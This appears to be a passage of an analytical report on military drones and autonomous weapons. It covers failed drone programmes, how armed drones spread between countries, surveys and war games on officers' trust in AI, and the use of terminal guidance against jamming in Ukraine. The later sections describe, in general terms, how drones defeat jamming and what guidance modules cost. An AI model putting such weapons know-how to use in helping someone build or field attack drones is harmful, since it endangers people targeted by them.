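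The pairing worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Pilots who were already busy also had to deal with faulty links. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the same drone for reconnaissance, while aviation units thought it "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army nevertheless continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end.

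Steckler served as an Army aviation officer in one of these squadrons. He writes that the Army named it the best aviation battalion of 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He is therefore well informed about how the Army rewarded units for persisting, but he may also feel more strongly about the programme than an outsider would.

Steckler criticises American forces, based on this case, for tending to add new machines to old ways of fighting and to stick with a choice even when it is failing. There are other examples of the first habit. The MQ-25 supports crewed fighters much as the Shadow was meant to support Apaches. General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre in 2016, opposed a larger drone force, warning that "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms". But adding new technology to an older system can also be the better choice. In the 1980s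 the Air Force got excellent radar pictures through cloud by fitting a new sensor to the U-2.

The second habit is less consistent. The Army spent more than a decade on Aquila, but the Air Force dropped its Vietnam drones within a few years of the war. Ehrhard said in 2010 that interest in drones had been "a cyclical phenomenon", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Performance alone does not explain which programmes lasted, because Amber was cancelled even though it worked, and the Shadow pairing continued despite failing.

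Who benefited from a drone program explains more. Officers in Apache units could earn praise by making the pairing with drones look successful, and they had few ways to report that it was not. After the enormous stealth drone of the 1980s was cancelled, members of Congress concerned about jobs pressed for a revival, and the Pentagon agreed to a much smaller version called DarkStar. It crashed on its second flight in 1996, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1999. Congress has also repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The Air Force has wanted for more than a decade to replace it with a drone that can better withstand jamming.

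## How fast other countries follow

Most countries will see others use autonomous weapons before they copy them, buy them, or look for a way to defeat them. Past military innovations have spread at very different speeds. Few navies have mastered carrier warfare in the eighty-odd years since Midway, but the number of countries with military drones rose from about 60 in 2010 to 95 in 2019, according to *Nearly 100 countries have military drones* (Pickrell, 2019).

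### Why few navies copied the carrier

Adoption-capacity theory holds that cost and organisational disruption slow an innovation's spread. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz tested it on carriers, British naval innovations around 1900, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers are both expensive and organisationally disruptive. USS Gerald R. Ford cost some $12 billion, and France took twelve years to build the Charles de Gaulle, according to the Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories*. Carriers are also harder to use in combat than to acquire. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* described the Chinese navy as only starting to become competent at it after two decades of work.

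Most countries never tried to acquire aircraft carriers. They bought submarines and anti-ship missiles that might sink one, or relied on an ally that had carriers. A country alarmed by a rival's autonomous drones can likewise buy jammers and decoys instead of copying the drones. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval strength in a few countries to the high fixed costs of fleets.

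Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation than aircraft carriers did. A country could spread the expense over many years, and even a crude bomb made it powerful. Many countries that could have built one still chose to accept American protection instead. Suicide bombing, by contrast, was cheap but hard for an established organisation to adopt. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA already had methods that worked and never took it up, while al-Qaeda did. The British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, which helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had fewer old ships to replace.

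These cases fit the theory, including its claim that disruptive innovations are a risk to established powers. But they differ in so many other ways that they can't show how much cost matters relative to disruption.

### Who bought armed drones

Enough countries have acquired drones for researchers to study their spread statistically. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data set on that spread and examined which countries sought drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

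*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. It found that regime type had no significant effect until 2010, but that from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. This is compatible with the earlier result. If democracies and autocracies both wanted drones and mixed regimes did not, comparing democracies with all other countries might show no difference.

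*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 essay reprinted in the magazine Majalla, attributes the change after 2010 to China's arrival as an exporter. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies at the time. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. The United States sold armed drones only to France, largely because a 1987 agreement on missile exports restricted sales of drones that could carry more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. China never formally joined that agreement. In July 2020 Washington reinterpreted the agreement to make slower drones, such as the Predator and Reaper, easier to export.

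The finding of no effect before 2011 is weak because only three countries, all democracies, had armed drones by then. The later result rests on more cases, but one supplier, China, accounts for most of them. This suggests a single exporter's decision can change who has a weapon even if countries' fears have not changed. China's sales were also small. Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites SIPRI's figure of 220 drones delivered to 16 countries in a decade, an average of about 14 each.

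Horowitz and colleagues also found that countries seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones. A government that buys drones for prestige may never train its forces to use them in combat.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. The last two rows come from Lawfare, which cites conflict data analysed by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

| Count | Earlier | Later |
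|---|---|---|
| Countries with military drones of any kind | About 60 (2010) | 95 (2019) |
| Countries that had obtained armed drones | 3 (before 2011) | 21 (2019) |
| States using drones | 16 (2018) | 40 (2023) |
| Non-state groups that launched a drone attack | 6 (2018) | 91 (2023) |

Counts of the countries with armed drones also differ. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) listed only 12 of the 95 countries as having them, perhaps because it counted countries with armed drones in current service and not every country that had ever obtained one.

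### Owning drones and fighting with them

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think such counts exaggerate the spread of drone warfare. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), they argue that developing advanced weapons requires laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them requires organisation and infrastructure. They tested this argument on reconnaissance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions such as the Harpy, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

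*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) compares counting drones without their infrastructure to counting trains without looking at the railway. Most countries lacked communications satellites, so they could not control a drone much more than 100 kilometres away. From the late 1990s, France funded several programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones, but in 2013 it gave up and bought the American Reaper. Iraq killed its own soldiers in its first drone strike.

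The same article also underestimated Turkey. It noted that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the twenty-year-old Predator, and predicted that catching up would get harder. Four years later Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenian tanks and artillery. Turkey has since become Africa's largest drone supplier, with 32 agreements, 28 of them since 2021, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation* (2025). *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (Feldstein, 2023) attributes the success of Turkey, Iran and Israel as suppliers to low costs, better performance and few export restrictions.

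The Gillis were still right that drones need support. In Libya, Turkish TB2 drones helped one side push its enemy back from Tripoli, but they worked alongside better air defences and jamming equipment.

Considering each kind of drone separately resolves much of the disagreement. A Reaper can stay up for many hours and fly more than 1,000 miles, but it needs satellites and experienced crews, and few countries can build or fully use anything similar. The Gillis' argument fits the Reaper well. A TB2 is simpler and its supplier is willing to sell it, so a country without an aircraft industry can acquire one. The statistics on armed drones mostly describe such purchases. Small commercial drones need even less, and neither the Gillis' theory nor the data on armed drones explains their spread well.

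In 2016 both camps expected air defences to limit what drones could do. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely win wars because they were too easy to shoot down. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) defended a similar view in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, describing air warfare as a lasting contest between hiding and finding. But vulnerability matters much less if a drone is attritable, meaning cheap enough that an army can accept losing many.

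The Gillis' argument is another reason to expect large swarms to spread more slowly than terminal guidance, because a swarm that coordinates with aircraft, satellites and other sensors would need most of the support they describe.

### The slow spread of electricity

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) develop the comparison between AI and electricity that Horowitz also makes. They call both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only after people have changed the equipment and organisations around them. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio, better control of naval guns, and factories that could mass-produce weapons, rather than the electric rays that one writer in 1896 expected to revolutionise war.

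These benefits took decades to arrive. American industry did not electrify widely until the 1920s, about 40 years after the main inventions. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to see who gained. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, made good electric mines and jammed Japanese radios in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines, and the Germans could read its marching orders.

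Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, to check whether Russia was simply bad at adopting technology. Russia came closer to matching Britain with submarines. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight. The gap is still sizeable, and sinkings depend on luck and opportunity as well as skill. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

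If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date deserves little weight, because armies can copy software in seconds, whereas electrification required building every dynamo. The argument that different uses spread at different speeds is stronger. Terminal guidance could be common long before armed forces have reorganised their supply, intelligence and command around AI. Ding and Dafoe expect that reorganisation to matter more than the weapons.

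Horowitz suggested that commercially developed AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Ding and Dafoe answer that it could instead preserve the gap if the strongest forces also have the best access to civilian engineers. Armed forces have had to compete with civilian employers for technical skills before. Around 1910, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while civilian firms paid about $100 for similar skills.

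Ding made a broader version of this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls American fears in the 1980s that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. Yet according to Ding and Dafoe's figures, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan by the early 2000s. Ding says in an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), that the leaders of past industrial revolutions spread new technologies throughout their economies and did not necessarily monopolise the inventions.

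If Ding is right, the first country to field an autonomous weapon gains little lasting advantage, so governments have less reason to skip tests to be first. They could still rush if they mistakenly believe they are in a race.

### Do autocracies want autonomy more?

Horowitz suggests that autocracies may like weapons that need fewer people. This makes sense, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, or join a coup. In CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann says that drones attract autocratic leaders by giving them more centralised control over the use of force.

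Fuhrmann was talking mainly about piloted drones, though, and the same wish for control could make a ruler dislike autonomous weapons. Headquarters can watch a piloted drone's video and order the pilot to stop, which it cannot do with a drone that hunts for targets out of radio contact. Rulers who fear coups also tend to discourage initiative among junior officers, and they would have to worry about whoever writes or updates the software. Chinese military writers disagree about how much to trust machines.

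Chinese supply explains the purchases of armed drones after 2011 at least as well as the view that autocracies want such weapons more. Democracies had been ahead earlier, making up two-thirds of the 34 countries listed with medium or large drones in 2011, according to Sauer and Schörnig's *Killer Drones*. The early leaders in autonomous functions were also mostly democracies, but this could reflect their richer industries more than their politics. None of this evidence separates rulers' desire for autonomous weapons from their ability to get them.

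The two arguments lead to different predictions about which weapons a distrustful ruler would buy. Such a ruler might readily accept an automated border gun whose settings only the central government can change, but refuse to let a captain release drones that search for their own targets. The ruler would be adopting bounded autonomy to protect the regime, without regard for bystanders.

Democracies have their own reasons to want autonomy, since it keeps their soldiers out of danger. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, add that ageing European populations make it harder to recruit enough soldiers. But democracies may have less willing suppliers. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and other robotics companies pledged not to weaponise their products.

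### What purchases do not show

Purchase data can show who bought a weapon and when, and sometimes why, but not how much control people keep over it. A country whose drones can operate with or without a person choosing the targets, as the V2U may, could let them start choosing targets without any change in the data.

Export terms for drones are only slight evidence of whether buyers have loosened human control. The United States required buyers of its drones to obey international law, and at one point even France needed permission to deploy armed Reapers. China imposes fewer restrictions, which gives its buyers more freedom to loosen human control but does not show that they have done so.

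Alliances might spread restrictions along with equipment. Herzog and Kunertova studied NATO documents and interviewed officials in Brussels, and found that the 32 allies differ widely in their interest in new technology. The United States spends several times as much on it as all of Europe. But NATO has long experience of setting common technical standards, and its members also hope to shape safety and ethical rules for AI. A shared testing standard could slow down a hasty member, if members apply it.

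Commercial parts weaken the older pattern most. A navy that wanted carriers needed shipyards, but a small unit can assemble armed drones from civilian products. Chávez and Swed (2021) argue in *The proliferation of drones to violent nonstate actors* that existing models of proliferation overlook civilian drone technology. Goxho (2026) describes mass adoption of cheap unmanned systems by states that previously had no access to them. Because these buyers can get equipment without a major power's approval, export controls designed for a few large aircraft will block little of it.

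Access to parts can also end suddenly. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces have turned Mavic drones from the Chinese company DJI into weapons, although DJI opposes their military use and Ukrainians worry about the security of their data. Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments before 1914, and its own factories could not make them when the First World War cut off the supply. An army that builds autonomous weapons from imported parts could field them quickly in peacetime but be unable to replace its losses in a war.

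## What officers say and do in surveys, experiments and war games

Purchase records rarely show whether officers would let a weapon choose its own targets, so researchers have studied the question through surveys, experiments and war games with officers. Most of this work is American, and none of it is based on observing people use autonomous weapons in combat. It suggests that officers are wary of handing decisions to machines, but that a war or a government could change the conditions that make them wary.

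### Troops who direct air strikes

From 2014 to early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American troops who direct or help to direct air strikes from the ground (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). The troops tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly soldiers were under fire. The drones had human pilots, so the troops were objecting to a pilot's distance from the fighting rather than to a machine's judgement.

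Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A soldier might accept that a drone can hit a building but still want a crewed jet when friendly troops are nearby. The researchers could not find the point at which confidence turns into trust.

They expected troops with more drone experience to prefer drones more often, but the evidence was weak. On average, only 20% of the strikes these troops had directed involved drones. Those with more drone experience did prefer drones slightly more often, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten even if experience made no difference. Personal contact with drone crews may matter more. Troops who had more contact than average were about twice as likely to prefer drones, although a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time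 in nine if contact made no difference.

The survey drew sharp replies in War on the Rocks. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected that Macdonald and Schneider's first article had not said how many respondents had ever called in a strike from a drone. Another reply cited the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, where a unit commander described endless demand for drone strikes although other aircraft were available. Commanders' requests in battle are better evidence than their answers to a researcher, but this quotation came from an Air Force news release, and the Air Force wanted its drones to look good. A CNAS (2018) response argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' complaints, such as the pilot's narrow "soda straw" view through the drone's camera.

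Macdonald and Schneider call their results a snapshot. They used a snowball sample, in which respondents recruit other respondents, so nobody can say how well the 450 troops surveyed represent the rest. The survey is still useful because these troops would have suffered from a drone's mistakes themselves. The troops had good reasons to be careful, many of which concerned faults that engineers could fix.

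### Senior officers and machines that decide

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has run the main experiments on what American officers think of military AI. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He divided them at random into five groups (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Four groups read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

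Compared with the fifth group, officers trusted AI 18.8% less when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5% less when people oversaw it. Of the four uses, officers most supported AI making battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they dislike because Army and Navy plans increasingly depend on it. But they may also have thought such a weapon worth having even if they would not fully rely on it, as armies have long thought about mines.

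A second experiment in the same month measured what would make officers trust AI more. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) gave each officer nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Each description varied nine features randomly and independently, including the machine's precision, the level of human control, the number of civilian deaths and which other countries had the technology, so he could estimate each feature's effect separately. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average trust; figures marked "about" are calculated from the effects he reports.

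| Feature | Version officers trusted more | Version officers trusted less |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Fewest: about 0.78 | Most: 0.47 |
| Precision | Highest: 0.70 | Lowest: 0.59 |
| Control | Shared between people and machine: 0.68 | Fully autonomous: 0.59 |
| Rules | International: 0.67 | None: about 0.58 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence: 0.68 | Strikes: about 0.61 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less, particularly for strikes. But a trust level of 0.59 equals about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. Civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much as autonomy did. One officer set a condition for strike systems with no human to hold accountable: "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." An officer who thinks this way would accept an autonomous weapon once it performed well enough.

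The weight officers gave to civilian deaths counts against the earlier argument that armed forces mainly correct faults that endanger their own side. But it is easy to express concern for civilians in a questionnaire. Lushenko also told the officers how many civilians would die, whereas a commander releasing a weapon has to guess.

The experiment also provides evidence about racing. Telling officers that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference to their trust, but in the five-group survey, officers who believed that other countries' adoption forced the United States to follow did tend to trust AI more. The nine-feature experiment is the better test of cause and effect because it was randomized. However, its officers may already have assumed that China and Russia were developing such weapons, so the description may have told them nothing new. Lushenko also did not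 ask whether they would shorten tests to keep up with a rival, which they could do without trusting the weapon more.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 100 officers took part in the experiment. They were a convenience sample, meaning people Lushenko could reach rather than a cross-section of the armed forces. Their answers were fairly consistent, matching 87% of the time when he repeated a scenario. It is less clear what they were judging, because the 2024 article presents the experiment as a study of machines on the battlefield and the 2026 article presents it as a study of strategic decisions. The scenario describes Army forces using a new technology, which fits the battlefield better.

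In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to winning. If they keep those views as they rise through the ranks, the American armed forces could become less cautious without any change of policy. But their views may change with experience, and one survey cannot show whether the views come from their generation or their age.

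### Following a machine's bad advice

Attitudes matter less if people do what a computer suggests. Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's advice automation bias, and unjustified rejection of it algorithm aversion. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed automation bias. The crew of the Vincennes showed something like algorithm aversion when they overlooked their own computer's accurate tracking data.

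*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, tested both tendencies in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding because they don't know what they are missing.

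If the pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could be worse than none. But the study measured "background" mostly by whether people had used AI or heard about it. Factual knowledge made up only a fifth of the score, and just 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

Familiarity with AI does not necessarily make people want autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023), by Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider, compared American public opinion in 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons.

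In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the nine-country experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 sample (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and its advice was randomly right or wrong.

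On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist a confident adviser. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice aircraft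 give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets may also have tried harder. Background in AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which further weakens the case that AI education made the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that aversion is the more common problem. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI also recommended. They define following advice as switching to the recommended answer, and the number of trials they report is close to the total number in which an AI gave advice on an easy aircraft.

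The cadets' reaction to testing is more informative. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% of those from advisers still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing. This supports Horowitz's view that soldiers care whether their equipment works. But the cadets saw only a description of the testing, not the results, so their caution would not protect against a weapon that a force wrongly described as well tested.

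Human supervision may also weaken as autonomous weapons improve, even if the written rules stay the same. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors from trusting a machine too much when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor who has seen a weapon get 99 cases right may stop checking, and so examine the hundredth less carefully than they would with a less reliable weapon.

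The West Point experiment tested only part of a supervisor's job. It could not measure failures to act when a machine raises no alarm, and no one was in danger. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. All attended an academy that teaches the responsible use of AI, so they are probably a favourable sample. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the work with sergeants and experienced officers, who would supervise most weapons.

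### War games

In a war game, players act as commanders or governments and respond to each other's moves. A war game can therefore show how cautious players remain when an opponent reacts, which a questionnaire cannot.

RAND ran such a game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players commanded forces with many autonomous systems in an East Asian crisis. Some set their systems to act autonomously to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. No officer gave Lushenko this reason for loosening control. Switching to automatic can work as a threat because it gives up the chance to hold back. A single game is only an illustration, though, and its designers had set out to explore this danger.

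Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games like experiments in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Groups of national security professionals played through similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players responded with more restraint when they lost a drone, since there were no airmen to avenge or rescue.

The two results are compatible, because Lin-Greenberg's players could decide that losing a drone did not justify a war, while in the RAND game machines made some of the moves before people could consider them. Machines may therefore calm a crisis when people decide how to respond to their loss, but escalate it when the machines choose what to attack. Players in both games knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than real commanders.

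### Getting used to automation

Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023), in *Evolving towards military innovation*, think autonomy often arrives more gradually than in surveys and games, which present it as something new that officers must accept or refuse. They interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one defence civil servant about using AI in command and control, the work of planning operations and directing units.

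The officers disagreed about how much to automate, but they drew on a shared experience of digital command systems, which the Australian Army had been installing for years as part of reorganisations that began in 2006 and 2011. Both reorganisations were influenced by American ideas. Neither achieved everything its planners had hoped for, and officers had mixed feelings about both. According to Neads and colleagues, because of this experience, enthusiasts and sceptics shared an idea of what automation was good for, and the army was settling on a middle course that built on its existing systems.

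Posen and Rosen both describe innovation as a struggle that one side wins. Neads and colleagues argue that officers can also reach a consensus through debate, because earlier reforms make some ideas seem sensible and others far-fetched. Armed forces also watch their allies, so several may gradually move in the same direction. On this view, officers who question a new technology are often making an honest judgement under uncertainty rather than defending their jobs.

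This is a useful correction to theories built around dramatic cases, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers chose people already involved in innovation, who were perhaps unlikely to reject it outright. The army they studied was at peace and mostly did not yet have the software under discussion. Command software is also easy to adopt under Horowitz's theory, because it leaves infantry and tank units in place. The agreement among Australian officers about planning tools does not show that officers would agree as calmly about a weapon that replaced a tank crew.

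If the gradual account is right, armed forces could add autonomy to existing equipment in small steps, much as navies loosened their control over carrier aircraft without planning to. Officers could then agree to more autonomy over ten years than they would have accepted all at once.

### Caution and orders from above

In 2024, a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI update, which was one of these small additions. Steckler blames the delay on a lack of doctrine and training, and treats it as a sign that officers will not use what they do not trust.

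The episode shows less than that. Steckler heard about it from one unnamed defence official and does not report what the software did or how long the delay lasted. Many captains would avoid changing any important software during a missile attack. This captain could also keep using the existing version, whereas a drone unit whose radio links no longer work may have no working alternative.

Still, the captain's decision matches what American officers say in surveys, and it mattered even though the captain had no say in what the Navy bought. Steckler makes the same point about the Shadow drones that Apache units left behind. The Army could order units to own Shadows but could not easily make them fly the drones in combat. A company commander explained that his unit had "more reliable and lethal" ways to watch the enemy.

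Ministers can still get around this kind of resistance. They can retire the older weapon so that officers cannot use it instead, or write procedures that tell crews to accept a machine's recommendation unless they can show it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues warn that such procedures could cause the same errors as automation bias even if every operator were sensible. An officer who refuses may also lose a command to someone more willing.

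Lushenko accepts that senior officers may have to adopt AI if politicians and their own superiors insist, but notes that they keep some freedom over how to develop it, train people and bring it into use. For an autonomous weapon, that freedom includes many of the decisions that determine whether its use is bounded. A minister can set overall limits, but commanders will usually choose the settings for a particular mission. Junior officers' caution is therefore more likely to affect how tightly a force bounds its weapons than how many it buys.

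Governments can also affect how cautious officers are. The war college officers trusted AI more when rules governed it, and the cadets listened more to an adviser described as well tested. A minister who wanted officers to use autonomous weapons sooner could therefore pay for good tests and publish the results. Announcing that a weapon had passed, without testing it well, might work almost as well until its users saw it fail.

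## Autonomy in the wars of 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have had to decide in combat how much a drone should do without its pilot. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Both armies have given their drones more autonomy within a few years, mostly so that a drone can finish an attack its pilot has begun. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces instead used AI software to help find and list targets, faster than people could examine each one closely.

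### Why pilots lose their drones

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands or the drone's satellite navigation by broadcasting strong signals on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and larger jammers with powerful generators to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

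A pilot can also lose the drone's video when no jammer is nearby, because hills and buildings block radio signals. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds. A lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the lorry has already left.

Terminal guidance addresses all these problems in the final part of the flight. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot enters a code before the mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link fades, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. After confirming a target, the pilot switches on the lock, and the software tracks the chosen point and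 steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course slightly to hit thinner armour.

A drone that must be within 300 metres of its target to lock on is already at the edge of a portable jammer's reach. By March 2025, developers had extended the lock-on range to about one kilometre in combat and two in the best conditions, so pilots could choose a target well before the jammer took effect.

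Visual navigation helps earlier in the flight, when jamming has blocked GPS. In one method, an onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite images. Some Ukrainian long-range drones use this method to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide, then follow a route of more than 1,000 points around air defences. Another method, visual odometry, tracks how ground features shift between frames to calculate how far the drone has moved. In August 2026 Steckler reported that visual navigation still struggled in poor visibility and in surroundings that changed quickly. Image matching worked best for high-flying aircraft, because small drones near the ground had no comparable stock of reference images.

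Operators may still take over for the attack itself. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. In early 2025 it flew parts of its route autonomously, but operators mostly steered the final approach by hand, following a 15-to-20-page plan that analysts had written for the specific target.

### How much guidance improves the odds

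The CSIS study is the source of a widely repeated claim that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they were estimates, not measurements, and some of the interviewees make the equipment. A drone counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without destroying it. The study also reports that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, but this figure follows from the same hit rates and is not separate evidence.

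The gain from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Elsewhere the study gives highly skilled operators an unaided success rate of 30 to 50%, so guidance would roughly double their hits rather than multiply them by four or more.

Guidance modules are cheap. The founder of The Fourth Law told CSIS in early 2025 that the company's module, a camera and a small computer board, cost around $50 to $100, well below the $300 that Steckler later reported. If a drone costs $500 and the module $300, a pilot who hits 15% of the time without guidance needs about 67 drones for ten hits, costing about $33,000. With guidance that works 75% of the time, ten hits take about 13 drones and cost less than $11,000. For a pilot who already hits 40% of the time, ten unaided hits cost $12,500, so the module saves little money unless the enemy is jamming heavily.

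Software therefore helps most where skill is scarce. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying a first-person-view drone well takes long practice. These figures help explain why Ukraine was still training so many pilots in 2025.

### A cable instead of autonomy

Armies can also defeat jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam and hills cannot block the signal. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine fly this way.

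However, the cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, and the cable's length limits its range. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that terminal guidance has the advantage of offering similar protection against jamming while preserving range and payload. The table compares the options.

| Method | What it does when radio fails | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
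|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Keeps the pilot connected | The pilot, who can turn away until impact | Weight and limited range |
| Terminal guidance | Completes the attack | The pilot, before the link fails | The pilot may be unable to stop it |
| Visual navigation | Brings the drone to the area | A planner or pilot | Poor visibility and changed landscapes |
| Onboard target selection | Finds something to attack | The software | Decoys, civilians and friendly troops |

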